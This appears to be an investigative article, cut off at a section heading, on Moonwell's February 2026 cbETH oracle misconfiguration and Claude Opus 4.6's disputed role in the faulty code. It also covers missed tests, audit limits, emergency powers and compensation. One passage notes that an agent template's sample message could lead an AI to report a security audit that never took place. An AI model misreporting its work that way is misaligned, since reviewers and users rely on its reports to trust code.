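The commit also does not normally include the developer's request, and different requests could have produced the same code. The contributor may have given Claude a list of markets and price sources that already paired cbETH with the cbETH/ETH feed, in which case Claude copied a human mistake. Or the contributor may have asked for wrappers on all remaining markets and left Claude to find the right source for each, in which case the mistake was Claude's.

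It is also unclear how much the contributor read. Claude Code can ask for permission at each step or run some commands without asking. Anthropic's published example settings let it run a project's tests without asking but block it from files that typically hold passwords. A commit doesn't record these settings, so a closely supervised commit looks the same as an unsupervised one.

Critics pointed to the number of commits on the contributor's GitHub profile, but the figure is weak evidence about pull request 578. Protos says the profile showed over 1,000 commits in the past week, or about one every ten minutes, day and night, and nobody could carefully review code at that rate. However, that week probably began around the time voting on MIP-X43 opened, so most of those commits would have come after the faulty change was finished. The total also doesn't show how large the commits were, and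 a commit may change a single word.

A missing co-author line also proves little. If some commits in the pull request lacked it, Claude could still have written them with the co-author setting turned off, or the contributor could have copied in code that Claude wrote in another program.

### The edits credited to Claude

Rekt gives the most detailed account of what Claude did, listing four edits as its "specific contributions":

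- **Number validation.** Claude fixed a check on the int256 values that Chainlink feeds return.
- **A guard against deploying an oracle twice.** Claude added a try/catch, an instruction that attempts a call and runs other code if the call fails. It let the deployment skip an oracle that it had already set up for another market.
- **Removal of an unused import.** An import makes code from another file available. This one was for ProxyAdmin, a standard contract for managing upgrades, and nothing in the file used it.
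- **A check that prices are positive.** Claude put in the test assertTrue(answer > 0).

The validation fix and the positive-price check may be the same repair. Programmers sometimes convert a signed number to an unsigned type before testing it. In Solidity, this turns −1 into 2²⁵⁶ − 1, which passes a test for "greater than zero". If Moonwell's earlier check worked this way, it would have accepted any negative price. Rekt wrote that the new version was meant "to properly catch negative oracle prices", which fits this explanation.

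None of the four edits removes the multiplication by the price of ether or sets the source of a price. Removing an unused import does not change what a program does. The positive-price check could not have altered the price because it only tests a number the feed has already returned.

The guard against duplicates is the edit closest to the error, because it deals with the link between markets and oracles. A faulty guard could in principle have given cbETH another market's oracle. But the obvious candidate, the ETH/USD oracle, would have priced cbETH at $1,964, about 11% too low. The deployment could only get $1.12 by using the exchange rate between cbETH and ether. There would have been no reason for the guard to select that rate unless somebody had already entered it as a source.

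Rekt's list does not support its later statement that "The AI made the error". The list does not clear Claude either, because it is incomplete. Somebody had to specify the markets and their price sources to switch on wrappers across two networks, and the list does not include that work. The contributor may have done it by hand, or Claude may have done it in a commit that Rekt did not describe.

The list looks more like a round of corrections than the first draft of a feature. GitHub's AI reviewer, Copilot, had left four comments on the pull request, and Rekt lists four edits. An unused import and a faulty number check are typical of what automated reviewers pick out. The contributor may have asked Claude to address Copilot's comments. If that was Claude's only part in the change, the wrong price source was probably already in the code. But the matching numbers could easily be a coincidence,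 and Pashov's reference to several commits suggests that Claude did more.

Git, the system that records Moonwell's commits, has a "blame" command that shows which commit last changed each line of a file. Someone could use it to check whether the commit behind the entry that sets the source for cbETH had the co-author line. If it did not, the case against Claude would be much weaker. Even if it did, Claude might have either written the entry or copied it from the contributor's instructions, and only the record of their session could show which. Pashov's post, Protos and Rekt do not report this check.

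### Whether Claude noticed the error

Rekt's claim that Claude "did not flag" the missing multiplication is better supported. The change went through with the error in it, and nobody has reported a warning from Claude. But a warning in Claude Code would appear on the developer's screen, not in the commit, so Claude could have raised the problem and the contributor dismissed it. That is unlikely, because the price was obviously wrong once someone pointed it out, but the public record cannot rule it out.

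It is also unclear how easily Claude could have noticed the error. The positive-price check suggests that it worked on code that handled the oracle's output. But it may never have seen the number 1.12, because the output of a successful test usually shows only that it passed. If the wrong feed was set by address in a configuration file, Claude would have had to look up what the feed returned, or at least infer it from the feed's name. A request for four small repairs would not have included checking every price source.

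The same model could sometimes find oracle flaws when researchers asked it to look for them. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) tested 26 AI agents on smart contracts with known vulnerabilities. The contracts from the crypto project Abracadabra had four serious flaws, and only four agents found any. Claude Opus 4.6 found at least two. One let an attacker manipulate an oracle, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only other model to find it. Only Claude found another, which required following a series of calls through three contracts. Every agent, including Claude, missed a rounding error in the same code. In another project, Sequence, Claude marked part of the code as secure even though it contained a serious flaw.

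Those results suggest that Opus 4.6 could have found Moonwell's error if asked to audit the pull request, but that nobody should have relied on it to do so. They are only a loose guide, because the test involved flaws in program logic, while Moonwell's error was probably a wrong configuration entry.

### Earlier use of Claude at Moonwell

Moonwell's developers were already familiar with Claude before February. By November 2025, their shared code contained a file of more than 300 lines that defined an AI agent called "solidity-engineer", for use "when writing or reviewing solidity code". The format matches the one Claude Code uses for specialised agents. The file set the agent's model to "inherit", so it would run on whatever model the developer had selected. After 5 February, that could have been Opus 4.6.

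Most of the file reads like a general template, with a few lines about Moonwell added. It had an instruction to read Moonwell's documentation before starting work, followed by long checklists, mostly of two or three words per item. The items included "Price oracles", "Oracle manipulation" and "Fork testing", which means running new code against a copy of the live blockchain. Full test coverage and a passed security audit were also on the checklists, but there was no instruction to confirm that a price was in dollars or close to the market price. The file also had a sample closing message with the words "passed security audit with zero critical issues". An agent that copied this message could have reported an audit that never took place, though there is no sign that this happened with pull request 578.

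A second file, CLAUDE.md, holds a project's standing instructions for Claude Code. Moonwell's contained only one instruction, which was to set a certain identification number to 0 when creating new proposals. Someone at Moonwell evidently expected Claude to help prepare governance proposals of the same kind as MIP-X43.

These files make it more believable that Claude did a substantial part of pull request 578, but they are not evidence of who wrote any particular line. A developer can ignore a specialised agent and write code by hand, and the files were in place at least two months before the faulty change.

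### The dates

Voting on MIP-X43 probably began around 10 February, and the proposal had to specify the exact oracle changes by then. The contributor therefore had about five days after the release of Opus 4.6 to make the commits that name the model, have them reviewed and prepare the vote. This estimate would shift by a day or two if the vote and timelock took more or less than the usual five days.

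Moonwell had been working on its wrappers for months, so the contributor may have written some of the code before Opus 4.6 was released on 5 February, by hand or with an older model. That code could still carry Opus 4.6's name, because the co-author line names the model that made the commit. A developer who started with one model and committed after switching to Opus 4.6 would have credited only the newer one. The date of the cbETH entry would be useful evidence, because if somebody committed the entry before the release, Opus 4.6 could have copied or overlooked the error but could not have introduced it.

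### What Moonwell and Anthropic said

Moonwell described the fault as an oracle misconfiguration, a description that does not identify the person or program that configured the oracle. The Cryptonomist reports that the recovery plan attributed borrowers' losses to protocol behaviour linked to MIP-X43, not to user error. Neither description addresses whether Claude was at fault. Rekt reports that Moonwell declined to comment. Protos, ForkLog and Rekt quote no statement from Anthropic about the case.

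## Why tests, the audit, reviewers and voters missed the error

BlockSec traces the error to a single entry in ChainlinkOracleConfigs.sol, the configuration file that lists the price source for each market. For cbETH on Base, the file listed cbETHETH_ORACLE, which gives the plain exchange rate, instead of the composite oracle. BlockSec does not report who wrote the entry, so its finding does not establish Claude's role in the error.

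Before the change took effect, Moonwell's developers tested it, GitHub's Copilot and human reviewers read it, and WELL holders voted on it. Moonwell had also commissioned an audit from Halborn. Pashov, who had publicly blamed Claude, at first thought Moonwell had no tests or audit, then learned of both. According to Web3 Is Going Just Great, he later softened his criticism of Claude and said even senior developers could have made the same mistake. He still faulted Moonwell for not testing rigorously enough.

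### The tests

The simplest test required every price to be above zero. Prices had 18 decimal places, so the test accepted prices as low as a quintillionth of a dollar, and it set no upper limit.

Moonwell's unit and integration tests were in a separate pull request. A unit test runs one piece of code by itself, usually with made-up inputs. A unit test of the wrapper might supply a price of 1.12 and check that the wrapper returns 1.12. That test would pass, because the wrapper worked correctly.

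An integration test runs several contracts together. In its guide for contributors, Moonwell tells developers to run each proposal on a fork, a private copy of the live blockchain, and then test that the system is "still operating normally". With cbETH priced at $1.12, users could still deposit, borrow, repay and liquidate, so a test of those functions would pass unless it also checked the amounts.

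The guide also describes a validation step that runs after the simulated proposal. The accounts of the loss don't cover what this step checked for MIP-X43. One natural design would be to compare each market's new price source with the one in the configuration file. That check would have missed the error because both would have been cbETHETH_ORACLE for cbETH. Such a test passes whenever the proposal sets the configured source, even if the developer configured the wrong one.

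An older test suite that Moonwell built for proposals on Moonbeam and Moonriver can have the same problem. The recommended setup has one file describing the expected state before a proposal and another describing the expected state afterwards, and the suite blocks any pull request whose tests fail. But if the same developer writes the proposal and both files, all three can contain the same wrong assumption.

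### Copilot and the human reviewers

According to Rekt, Copilot examined all four changed files and left comments, but it did not catch the missing multiplication. Rekt does not report what the comments said.

The entry's name, cbETHETH_ORACLE, was a clue because it includes both currencies, but a reader had to notice the second "ETH" and know that Moonwell's lending contracts use prices in dollars. The word "ORACLE" was also misleading. In its address lists, Moonwell calls the plain wrsETH rate an exchange rate and only the finished price an oracle, so a reader used to those labels could easily take cbETHETH_ORACLE for a finished price. The number 1.12 probably appeared nowhere in the pull request, so a reviewer had to query the feed or run the proposal on a fork to see it.

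The human reviewers also had some reason to treat the change as routine. An earlier proposal, MIP-X38, had put wrappers on three feeds, and MIP-X43 did the same for the remaining markets. cbETH was an exception in a long list because it had two feeds.

Rekt quotes another explanation from Patrick Collins of the security firm Cyfrin: "AI is really good at convincing you that your code is good." This may have contributed if the tidy repairs elsewhere in the pull request made reviewers less careful, but the faulty entry itself would have looked the same if a person had typed it.

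### Halborn's audit

Rekt, Protos and BlockSec do not mention the Halborn audit in their accounts of the loss, so it is unclear whether the audit covered the configuration file. The scope matters because auditors examine the files a client gives them. In the summer of 2023, one Halborn engineer spent four weeks on contracts Moonwell provided. Halborn's *Protocol Updates* (2024) describes a two-day audit of five files. One of them, mip-m00.sol, was a governance proposal, so Moonwell sometimes included proposal code. Another Halborn audit, in February 2025, took three days.

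Even so, the audit probably left out the entry for cbETH. OpenZeppelin, another security firm, writes that audits do not typically examine how a protocol configures outside services when it deploys its contracts. OpenZeppelin has an interest in saying this, because it sells a service that checks such configurations, but the description fits a wrong price source well. The dates are also some evidence that the entry was left out. The contributor had only about five days between the release of Claude Opus 4.6 and the likely start of the vote. Halborn could have done a two-day audit in that time, but it seems more likely that it had audited the wrapper contracts earlier. Such an audit would have found nothing wrong, because the wrapper correctly passed on the number from its feed.

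If the audit did include ChainlinkOracleConfigs.sol, then Halborn missed the error as well.

### The vote

The 99.1% majority for MIP-X43 is little evidence of how many WELL holders checked the code. They were voting on whether Moonwell should earn revenue from liquidations in more markets, and few had reason to object.

Voters needed some skill to check cbETH. A governance proposal identifies contracts by their 42-character addresses, so a voter had to find the right address among those for the other markets on two networks, look up the contract and query its price.

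Voters could probably have seen the wrong price before it took effect. Under Moonwell's guide, developers deploy new contracts before they prepare the proposal, which has to include the contracts' addresses. If the developers followed that order, the cbETH wrapper was already on the blockchain when voting opened. For about five days, anyone, including someone hoping to profit from the mistake, could have queried it for free and seen 1.12. Rekt and Protos report no warning from a voter.

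Mikko Ohtamaa of the crypto firm Trading Strategy argued that the person who deploys a change should also check it by hand, as part of the governance process. One query to the new wrapper would have revealed the error.

### Ohtamaa's experiment with Claude

After the loss, Ohtamaa gave Claude the pull request and asked it to check "what oracle address is incorrect and why". He added that the address was making the ether rate wrong. Rekt quotes the prompt but does not include Claude's answer or name the version.

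The prompt revealed most of the problem by stating that an address was wrong and that the error affected a price involving ether. A correct answer would show that someone could identify the bad entry from the pull request without inside knowledge of Moonwell. If Claude failed even with those hints, it would be unlikely to find the error without them.

But a correct answer would not show that Claude would have noticed the error in an ordinary review, where any line in four files might be at fault. Nor would it show how often Claude raises false alarms, because a model asked which address is wrong may name one even when all of them are right. A fairer experiment would have Claude do a general review many times, including on versions of the pull request with the correct cbETH entry.

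Ohtamaa's main argument, which does not depend on the experiment, is that automated integration tests catch this kind of error whether a person or an AI wrote the code. He said that in Moonwell's case "there was no test case for price sanity" in either the tests or the live contracts. According to Protos, he also said that Claude can write such tests.

This error was easy to test for, but Moonwell's integration tests missed it because nobody had thought to test the prices. A developer who simply asks Claude for tests could get more tests that compare a configuration with itself.

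### A test that would have stopped MIP-X43

BlockSec recommends checking before deployment that each asset has its intended price source. That works only if the person checking knows which source is the right one. Comparing prices is safer, and it takes a few lines of pseudocode:

```
fork = private copy of the live blockchain

for each market on the fork:
    before[market] = price that the lending contracts use

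run the proposal on the fork

for each market on the fork:
    after = price that the lending contracts use
    if after differs from before[market] by more than 2%:
        stop and report the market
```

For cbETH, the test would have reported a 99.95% fall in price. A developer could write this test without knowing that cbETH requires two feeds or what any asset should cost. Moonwell's framework could already run proposals on a fork, so only the two loops would be new.

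The limit can be tight because nobody trades on the fork. Both prices come from the same copied market data, so a large difference must come from the proposal. A small difference can remain if the old and new sources last updated at different times.

Timelocks make proposals harder to simulate realistically. The simulation has to move the fork's clock forward past the delay, which makes the copied price feeds look out of date and can cause a proposal to fail even when nothing is wrong with it. The crypto project Olympus DAO solves this in its own proposal tests by keeping the prices from the fork but moving their timestamps to the simulated time of execution.

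The test also can't check the first price in a new market, because there is no earlier price to compare it with. Developers would have to compare it with an outside source. A proposal that corrects a wrong price would also fail the test, so a person would have had to approve an exception for the repair of the cbETH oracle.

### Moonwell's two earlier price failures

Moonwell had lost money to wrong prices twice in the four months before MIP-X43. In both cases the price went wrong while the market was already running, so a test of new proposals would not have helped.

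During the crash of 10 October 2025, Chainlink's prices for three volatile tokens differed from those on exchanges. Protos reports $12 million in liquidations. According to Rekt, an attacker used flash loans, which are taken out and repaid within one transaction, and borrowed 85–88% of the collateral's reported value.

Those details suggest the following trade. Suppose a token costs $80 on an exchange, but Moonwell values it at $100. The attacker borrows $80 to buy the token, deposits it on Moonwell, borrows $88 against it and never repays Moonwell. After repaying the first loan, the attacker keeps $8, less fees. With an 88% borrowing limit, the trade is profitable before fees whenever the exchange price is more than 12% below the price Moonwell uses.

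The error on 4 November was far larger. A hack of the exchange Balancer had disrupted trading in rsETH, the token behind wrsETH, and Moonwell took its price for wrsETH from the market. The Chainlink feed then reported that one wrsETH was worth 1,649,934 ether, or about $5.8 billion, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell accrues almost $3.7 million of bad debt after oracle malfunction*. An attacker began borrowing against wrsETH within 30 seconds.

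Behnke (2025), in *Explained*, describes the method. The attacker deposited 0.02 wrsETH, which was really worth about $70, and borrowed 20 wstETH, worth more than $70,000. By repeating this, the attacker gained 295 ether, or about $1 million. (Behnke puts the false price at $5.8 million, but 1.65 million ether at around $3,500 each comes to $5.8 billion.)

On 11 November, Behnke wrote for Halborn, Moonwell's own auditor, that Moonwell relied on a single price source and had no guardrails against unrealistic prices. Moonwell changed its source for wrsETH. Its address lists mark the old composite oracle as deprecated and add a new one, along with an exchange rate feed. But by Ohtamaa's account, the live contracts still had no general check on prices three months later, when cbETH fell to $1.12.

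The three failures left bad debts of $1.7 million, $3.7 million and $1.78 million, about $7.2 million in total. Rekt gives the total as $7.8 million in one place and $7 million in another.

### Whether price limits would have stopped all three

A live price limit is a rule in the contracts that rejects an implausible price. The table compares two such limits with the test of new proposals. The thresholds are only examples.

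| Check | October 2025 | November 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare prices before and after each proposal | No | No | Yes |
| Reject a live price that is more than double or less than half the previous one | Probably not | Yes | Yes, if the previous price survives a change of feed |
| Reject a live price more than 10% away from the price on exchanges | Probably | Probably | Yes |

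The loose limit in the second row would have prevented the two larger failures, which caused about $5.5 million of the bad debt. In February, it would have worked only if the developers had put the limit and the previous price in a contract that stays in place when a feed changes, such as Moonwell's ChainlinkOracle contract, which assigns a feed to each market. If they had stored the previous price in the feed or its wrapper, MIP-X43 would have replaced it along with the feed, and the new wrapper would have compared 1.12 with 1.12.

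The October trade could make a profit with a price gap of little more than 12%, so only a tight limit on that gap would have stopped it. In a crash, a tight limit can also reject correct prices, because exchange prices swing sharply and feeds lag behind them. Without an accepted price, liquidations stop just when lenders most need them. When price sources differ, a protocol could block new loans and still allow liquidations, but liquidators might then act on a wrong price, as they did with cbETH.

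Comparing prices with those on exchanges also fails if somebody manipulates the exchange price, as the MAMO attacker did in August 2026.

### Aave's faulty price cap

A price limit can itself be wrong. The lending protocol Aave uses a system called CAPO to cap the price of tokens such as wstETH, whose exchange rate with ether normally rises slowly. In March 2026, the cap was too low, so Aave priced wstETH about 2.85% below its true rate. The risk firm Chaos Labs attributed the error to a mismatch between a stored exchange rate and its timestamp (Miller, 2026, *Aave's Oracle Incident Causes $26 Million in Liquidations*).

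In simplified form, a cap of this kind works as follows:

highest accepted rate = stored rate + allowed monthly growth × months since the stored date

Suppose the stored rate is 1.20 ether and the allowed growth is 0.01 a month. Four months later the cap is 1.24, so a true rate of 1.23 passes. If somebody changes the stored date to today but leaves the rate at 1.20, the cap drops to 1.20 and the contract cuts the correct rate by about 2.4%.

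An error of this size affects only borrowers already close to their limit, but some of them had very large loans. KeeperHub's *Two Oracle Failures. Thirty Days. The Same Root Cause* counts $27 million in liquidated positions across 34 accounts, an average of almost $800,000. Liquidators earned 499 ether in bonuses, or about $1 million if ether was still near $2,000. The bonuses were less than 4% of the amount liquidated because these liquidators, unlike those at Moonwell, paid nearly full value for the collateral.

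The before-and-after test would have caught a 2.85% error if its limit were 2%, but not if it were 5%. The exchange rates of staking tokens barely change from day to day, so developers could set a much tighter limit for them.

KeeperHub draws a different lesson from the two cases and recommends software that continuously compares a protocol's prices with independent sources and raises an alarm or pauses borrowing when they diverge. KeeperHub sells such a monitor and says it reacts before liquidations can start. At Moonwell, an outside monitor would have been too late to stop the first liquidations, which happened in the same block as the wrong price.

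## Containing the damage and repaying borrowers

MIP-X43 took effect at 18:01 UTC on 15 February, and Anthias Labs noticed the wrong price about four minutes later. The firm cut the borrow cap for cbETH to 0.01 cbETH, worth about $22 at the true price, which ended the over-borrowing. Liquidators could still take collateral from existing loans, and under Moonwell's normal process only a vote of WELL holders could replace the price source.

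### Why the cap did not stop liquidations

Anthias could cut the cap on its own because WELL holders had made it cap guardian for all of Moonwell's core markets, according to Moonwell's *Nomination*, a proposal from June 2025. When a user asks to borrow cbETH, the contract adds the new loan to the cbETH already on loan and refuses the request if the total exceeds the cap. Far more than the new cap of 0.01 cbETH was already on loan, so every new request failed. Compound's code treats a cap of zero as no cap, so setting it to zero would have let borrowing continue.

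A liquidation does not trigger this check. The liquidator repays part of a debt, which lowers the amount on loan, and receives collateral that the borrower deposited. Existing loans also stay in place, no matter how far they exceed the new cap.

Correcting the price meant changing the market's price source, as MIP-X43 had done, so it needed the same approval. That process takes five days, with three for voting, one for the timelock and probably one for collecting votes from other networks. Even if Moonwell had opened a vote that evening, the correction could not have taken effect before 20 February. Moonwell's later compensation proposal covers liquidations only up to 18 February, so a borrower who lost cbETH on the 19th would have received nothing unless Moonwell extended the period.

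### Whether a guardian could have paused liquidations

Moonwell's documents suggest that its Security Council could have paused liquidations without a vote. Voters approved the council in May 2024 as a small group of firms and individuals who jointly hold several emergency powers. Its Pause Guardian role lets it switch off deposits, borrowing, transfers and liquidations to limit "any potential loss of funds or bad debt accrual".

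Anthias joined the Council in July 2025, when it replaced Gauntlet as risk manager. According to the nomination, the risk manager needed "emergency access to respond swiftly to vulnerabilities". Anthias, which noticed the wrong price, therefore also had a say in whether to pause liquidations. It probably could not pause them alone, because the Council acts through a multisig, a shared wallet that normally requires several members to sign.

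There is no report that the Council used this power. Rekt wrote that liquidations continued after the cap was in place, and the recovery plan includes liquidations from the following days. Unless Moonwell had changed these roles since 2024, an emergency multisig could have acted, although Rekt wrote that there was "No emergency multisig to blame".

A pause would have come too late for most borrowers. According to Rekt, liquidators had already taken 1,096 cbETH when Anthias cut the cap. They took an estimated 122 cbETH more afterward, so a pause at 18:05 would have saved roughly $270,000. Because bots usually liquidate exposed loans immediately, the later victims may have been borrowers whose other collateral initially kept them within their borrowing limits.

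Pausing liquidations is also risky. If ether had fallen sharply during the five days, the collateral for ordinary loans could have become worth less than the debt, with nobody able to liquidate them. How much of Moonwell this would have affected depends on how the pause works. Gauntlet's *guide to protocol risk controls* describes pauses for individual assets, which would have let the Council protect cbETH alone. But Moonwell's code derives from Compound, where the guardian stops liquidations by pausing "seize", the step that transfers collateral, as OpenZeppelin (2019) explains. In Compound, that pause applies to every market at once.

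The 2024 text contradicts itself by saying both that the guardian can lift a pause at any time and that only a governance proposal can. This would have made little difference in February, because Moonwell needed a proposal to correct the oracle anyway and could have used it to lift the pause too.

The text describes two further emergency powers. One guardian can fast-track proposals past the 24-hour timelock, a power meant for use if Wormhole, the service that carries Moonwell's decisions between networks, is attacked. Another guardian, the "Break Glass Guardian", can transfer control of the protocol to an address chosen in advance.

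| Emergency power | Needs a vote? | Effect on the cbETH error |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the borrow cap | No | Stopped new cbETH loans |
| Pause liquidations | No | Would have protected the remaining collateral |
| Fast-track a proposal | Yes | Might have saved one of the five days |
| Break glass | No | Might have allowed a new oracle without a vote |

Rekt's statement that the five-day process "could not be bypassed" is therefore true of normal governance, but the last power may have offered a way around it. Using that power to repair one market would have given a few people control over all of them, and Moonwell would have needed another vote to take that control back.

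### What the delay protects against

An attempted takeover five weeks later showed why Moonwell does not let changes take effect immediately. On 24 March 2026, an attacker bought about 40 million MFAM, the token that governs Moonwell's deployment on Moonriver. The attacker then submitted a proposal called "Protocol Recovery - Admin Migration" and cast enough votes for it to pass the minimum turnout. This took 11 minutes and cost $1,808, according to DL News' *How an attacker spent just $1,808 to hold an entire crypto project*.

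The proposal would have given the attacker's contract control of seven lending markets, the contract that sets their borrowing rules, and the oracle. The Block's *DeFi lender Moonwell faces governance attack* (2026) reported that about $1.08 million in user funds was at risk, almost 600 times what the attacker had spent. The security firm Blockful found that the attacker's contract already contained the transactions needed to drain the markets.

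The governance attack targeted Moonwell's deprecated Moonriver deployment, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell faces $1 million governance attack*. Moonwell had closed that deployment to new borrowing in January, but some users still had money there. DL News overstated the threat by describing it as an attempt to take over "the entire Moonwell protocol", which had about $85 million in deposits.

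MFAM was cheap partly because Moonwell was retiring it. The February recovery plan offered to exchange MFAM for WELL, but only for people who held MFAM when Moonwell submitted the plan. Tokens that the attacker bought in March would not have qualified, but they still carried votes. The market was also thin. At the price before the purchase, 40 million MFAM would have cost $1,000. The attacker probably paid most of the other $808 because their own buying pushed up the price.

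Voting stayed open until 27 March, which gave other holders time to respond. By the 26th, 68% of the votes were against the proposal. Blockful still urged Moonwell to use the Break Glass Guardian, because the attacker might have more MFAM in hidden wallets and vote with it at the last moment. If the attacker's 40 million votes were the only ones in favour, about 85 million were against. The attacker would have needed about 45 million more to tie the vote, which would have cost about $2,000 at the average price they had paid for the first 40 million.

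The attempted takeover in March probably failed. Harrison, writing in August, counted four loss incidents at Moonwell in less than a year and described all of them as related to prices, so the count does not include a takeover.

Without a delay, the attacker could have controlled the Moonriver markets within minutes. Letting a guardian install any new oracle immediately would create a similar risk, because anyone who gained control of that role could set false prices. A safer emergency power would let a guardian restore a market's previous price source but not choose a new one. On 15 February, a guardian could have used this power to restore the source that had priced cbETH correctly until 18:01. The power would not have helped with wrsETH in November 2025, when the existing source failed.

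### The recovery plan

A few days after the loss, Moonwell published a plan to compensate the roughly 181 borrowers for their $2.68 million of net losses, calculated at $2,200 per cbETH. These users "were harmed through no fault of their own", according to the proposal as quoted by MEXC.

The money was to come in two parts:

- **About $310,000 at once.** This would come from the Apollo Treasury, which belonged to MFAM holders, and borrowers would share it in proportion to their losses.
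- **About $2.37 million over time.** This would come from Moonwell's future fees and its OEV revenue, the income that MIP-X43 was meant to increase.

The first payment would cover 11.6% of each loss. A borrower with the average net loss of $14,800 would receive about $1,700 at first and wait for the other $13,100.

MFAM holders had to vote first because the plan would spend their treasury on losses in a deployment they did not govern. In return, they would receive 1.5 stkWELL, a locked form of WELL, for each MFAM. WELL holders would then vote on the treasury payment, the use of future revenue and the authority to carry out the plan, according to *Moonwell Introduces Recovery Plan And DAO Consolidation Strategy After Oracle Misconfiguration Incident*.

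Accounts differ on what happens after 12 months. According to MEXC, borrowers lose any money they have not claimed by then. The Cryptonomist reports the same deadline, but also says the repayments from revenue would run "for up to 12 months". If the repayments end then, Moonwell would need to set aside almost $200,000 a month to pay borrowers in full.

The fixed price of $2,200 makes claims simple to calculate, but borrowers lose out if cbETH rises above it. In late August, when ether was at about $2,500, one cbETH was worth about $2,800, so full compensation for one token would have bought less than 80% of a replacement.

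The plan could also pay some borrowers too much. In the earlier example, a borrower had 1 cbETH and a $1,000 loan. The net loss is about $2,199, but the borrower still has the $1,000 in cash and owes $999. Full compensation restores the original position only if the borrower repays the $999. Otherwise, the borrower ends up $999 ahead and the lenders are still short. Neither MEXC nor The Cryptonomist mentions a requirement to repay the debt first.

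### What borrowers have received

Moonwell has paid some compensation. Crypto Briefing reported on 11 August, in a headline carried in FXEmpire's news feed, that the cbETH "remediation reaches third round as Moonwell distributes 147 ETH to affected users". Voters presumably approved at least part of the plan, but the results of the two votes are not established.

At the late August price, 147 ether was worth about $370,000, or 14% of the net losses. It is unclear from the headline whether this was the third payment alone or the total so far. If it was the total, borrowers had received little more than the original $310,000 after six months. If it was one of three similar payments, they had received around 40% of their losses.

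### Who bore the bad debt

These payments compensate borrowers for lost collateral but do not by themselves repay the $1.78 million of bad debt, which is a loss for the users who supplied the assets. Suppliers of cbETH bore the largest share, about $1.03 million, followed by suppliers of ether and USDC.

Suppliers' balances stay the same on screen, but the pool holds less than it owes them. Suppliers who withdraw early can get everything back, which leaves the shortfall to the rest unless Moonwell covers it or the borrowers repay.

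Moonwell had covered such losses before. In November 2025, 91.6% of WELL holders' votes favoured using reserves for the $1.7 million of bad debt from the October crash. Fechuky had proposed this in *Remediation of Bad Debt From 10/10 Using Reserves*. Rekt reports that in February, users on Moonwell's forum cited the vote as a precedent.

According to Fechuky's account, Moonwell was pricing three tokens too low in October, and the attacker borrowed them at those prices and sold them for more elsewhere, much as the over-borrowers later did with cbETH. This also corrects the previous section, which described the attacker as depositing overpriced tokens.

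The precedent was of limited use in February, because the reserves had been too small even in November. At that time Moonwell held about $1.7 million of USDC and ether in reserve on Base, against roughly $5 million of combined bad debt from October and the wrsETH failure. Fechuky proposed spending the reserves first in the markets that users cared about most and repaying the rest, about $3.3 million, from future revenue.

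The February plan drew on the same revenue. The older bad debt, the new bad debt and the $2.37 million for borrowers totaled about $7.4 million, more than four times the November reserves. The true figure may have been lower, because Moonwell could have repaid some of the older debt by then, and compensated borrowers might use the money to repay their loans.

The February bad debt may still have been outstanding in late August. CryptoSlate reported in a 26 August headline that Moonwell "has a $1.8M liquidity hole and its latest plan allocates $0 to fix it". The amount matches the cbETH bad debt, but the headline does not give the cause of the shortfall. If the shortfall is that debt, suppliers had carried the loss for more than six months.

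### Later losses at Moonwell

In May 2026, while repayments were under way, Moonwell was preparing to expand to Ethereum's main network. A market there could bring in more fees for the borrowers, but it would need time and incentives to attract users. By September, there was a Moonwell proposal to rebalance incentives between Ethereum and Base, according to another headline in FXEmpire's feed.

The MAMO attack on 27 August was a much larger setback. The attacker reportedly spent $7 million on MAMO and later sold it at a loss of about $3.8 million. The borrowed assets brought in about $8.7 million, so the attacker's profit was about $4.9 million.

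Moonwell again responded by cutting caps, reducing all borrow caps and the supply caps for MAMO and WELL to one wei, the smallest possible unit. Caps work better against this kind of attack than against the cbETH error because the attacker has to take out new loans. But the security firm Blockaid did not raise the alarm until about an hour after the attack began, when most of the damage may already have been done. The reports attribute the loss to market manipulation and do not connect it to AI-written code.

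The attack probably made it harder to repay the cbETH borrowers. Moonwell's fees come largely from interest on loans, and the cap cuts temporarily stopped new borrowing in every market. Suppliers with new losses also began asking for compensation. The last cbETH payment on record was made two weeks before the attack, but nobody has reported that Moonwell stopped the payments because of it.

The market for cbBTC, Coinbase's token for bitcoin, was hit worst. By late October it had 54.87 cbBTC of bad debt, worth $4.29 million, and 0.162 cbBTC in reserves, according to Basis Desk's *Moonwell cbBTC Suppliers Request Bad-Debt Remediation Plan* (2026). Anthias had estimated in September that cash and healthy loans backed about 22% of what suppliers were owed.

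On 3 November, a cbBTC supplier formally asked Moonwell for a repayment plan. The supplier wrote that two recent proposals had changed how interest built up on the bad loans but had provided no compensation. Whenever a borrower repaid some cbBTC, automated scripts withdrew it before ordinary suppliers could, so the supplier asked for a queue that would share repayments in proportion to each deposit. The supplier also asked whether Moonwell's foundation would contribute money from its own treasury.

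## How much of the loss can be put down to AI

Auditors and developers argued about the cause. Collins thought reviewers let AI's mistakes through because the wrong code looks right. Pashov first blamed Claude but later said a senior developer could have made the same mistake. Fraser Edwards, chief executive of the digital identity company cheqd, argued that developers should treat AI-written code as untrusted and review it strictly. These positions overlap, and the best way to test them is to ask what would have changed if a person had written every line.

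### The case for each position

Rekt quotes Collins comparing AI to a smart, fast-working recent graduate who "is actually still kind of an idiot". When an inexperienced programmer misunderstands a task, the code is often untidy too, which makes a reviewer slow down. But AI writes tidy code with the usual checks even when it has misunderstood the task, so more of its mistakes could get through review, even if it makes no more of them than people do.

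Some research supports this. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites work by Ji and colleagues on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. They report that developers skip critical review of AI-written code and rate it as more secure than code written by people, despite evidence to the contrary.

Pashov's later view starts from the fact that people confuse units even without AI. On 6 February, nine days before the Moonwell loss, an employee of the South Korean exchange Bithumb entered "BTC" instead of "KRW" while distributing promotional rewards, according to MEXC's *Claude Opus 4.6 blamed after $1.78M exploit hits Moonwell* (2026). The exchange credited customers with about 620,000 bitcoin, worth over $40 billion. The same number of won would have been worth a few hundred dollars. If such errors are inevitable, the important failure at Moonwell was that no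 check stopped the error there. Cos of SlowMist called the Moonwell error a "very low-level mistake", the kind that checks should catch most easily.

Edwards's rule borrows the term "untrusted input" from software security, where it means data from outside, such as text a visitor types into a website, that a program must check before using. A team that treated AI-written code this way would assume it was wrong until it had passed tests and review. The rule makes sense even if AI makes fewer mistakes than people, because a single mistake in a lending protocol can cost millions.

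Pashov and Collins both work in smart contract security, so they stand to gain if developers buy more audits. That does not make their arguments wrong, but Pashov sells the kind of "rigorous audits with experienced whitehats" that he recommends.

### If a person had written every line

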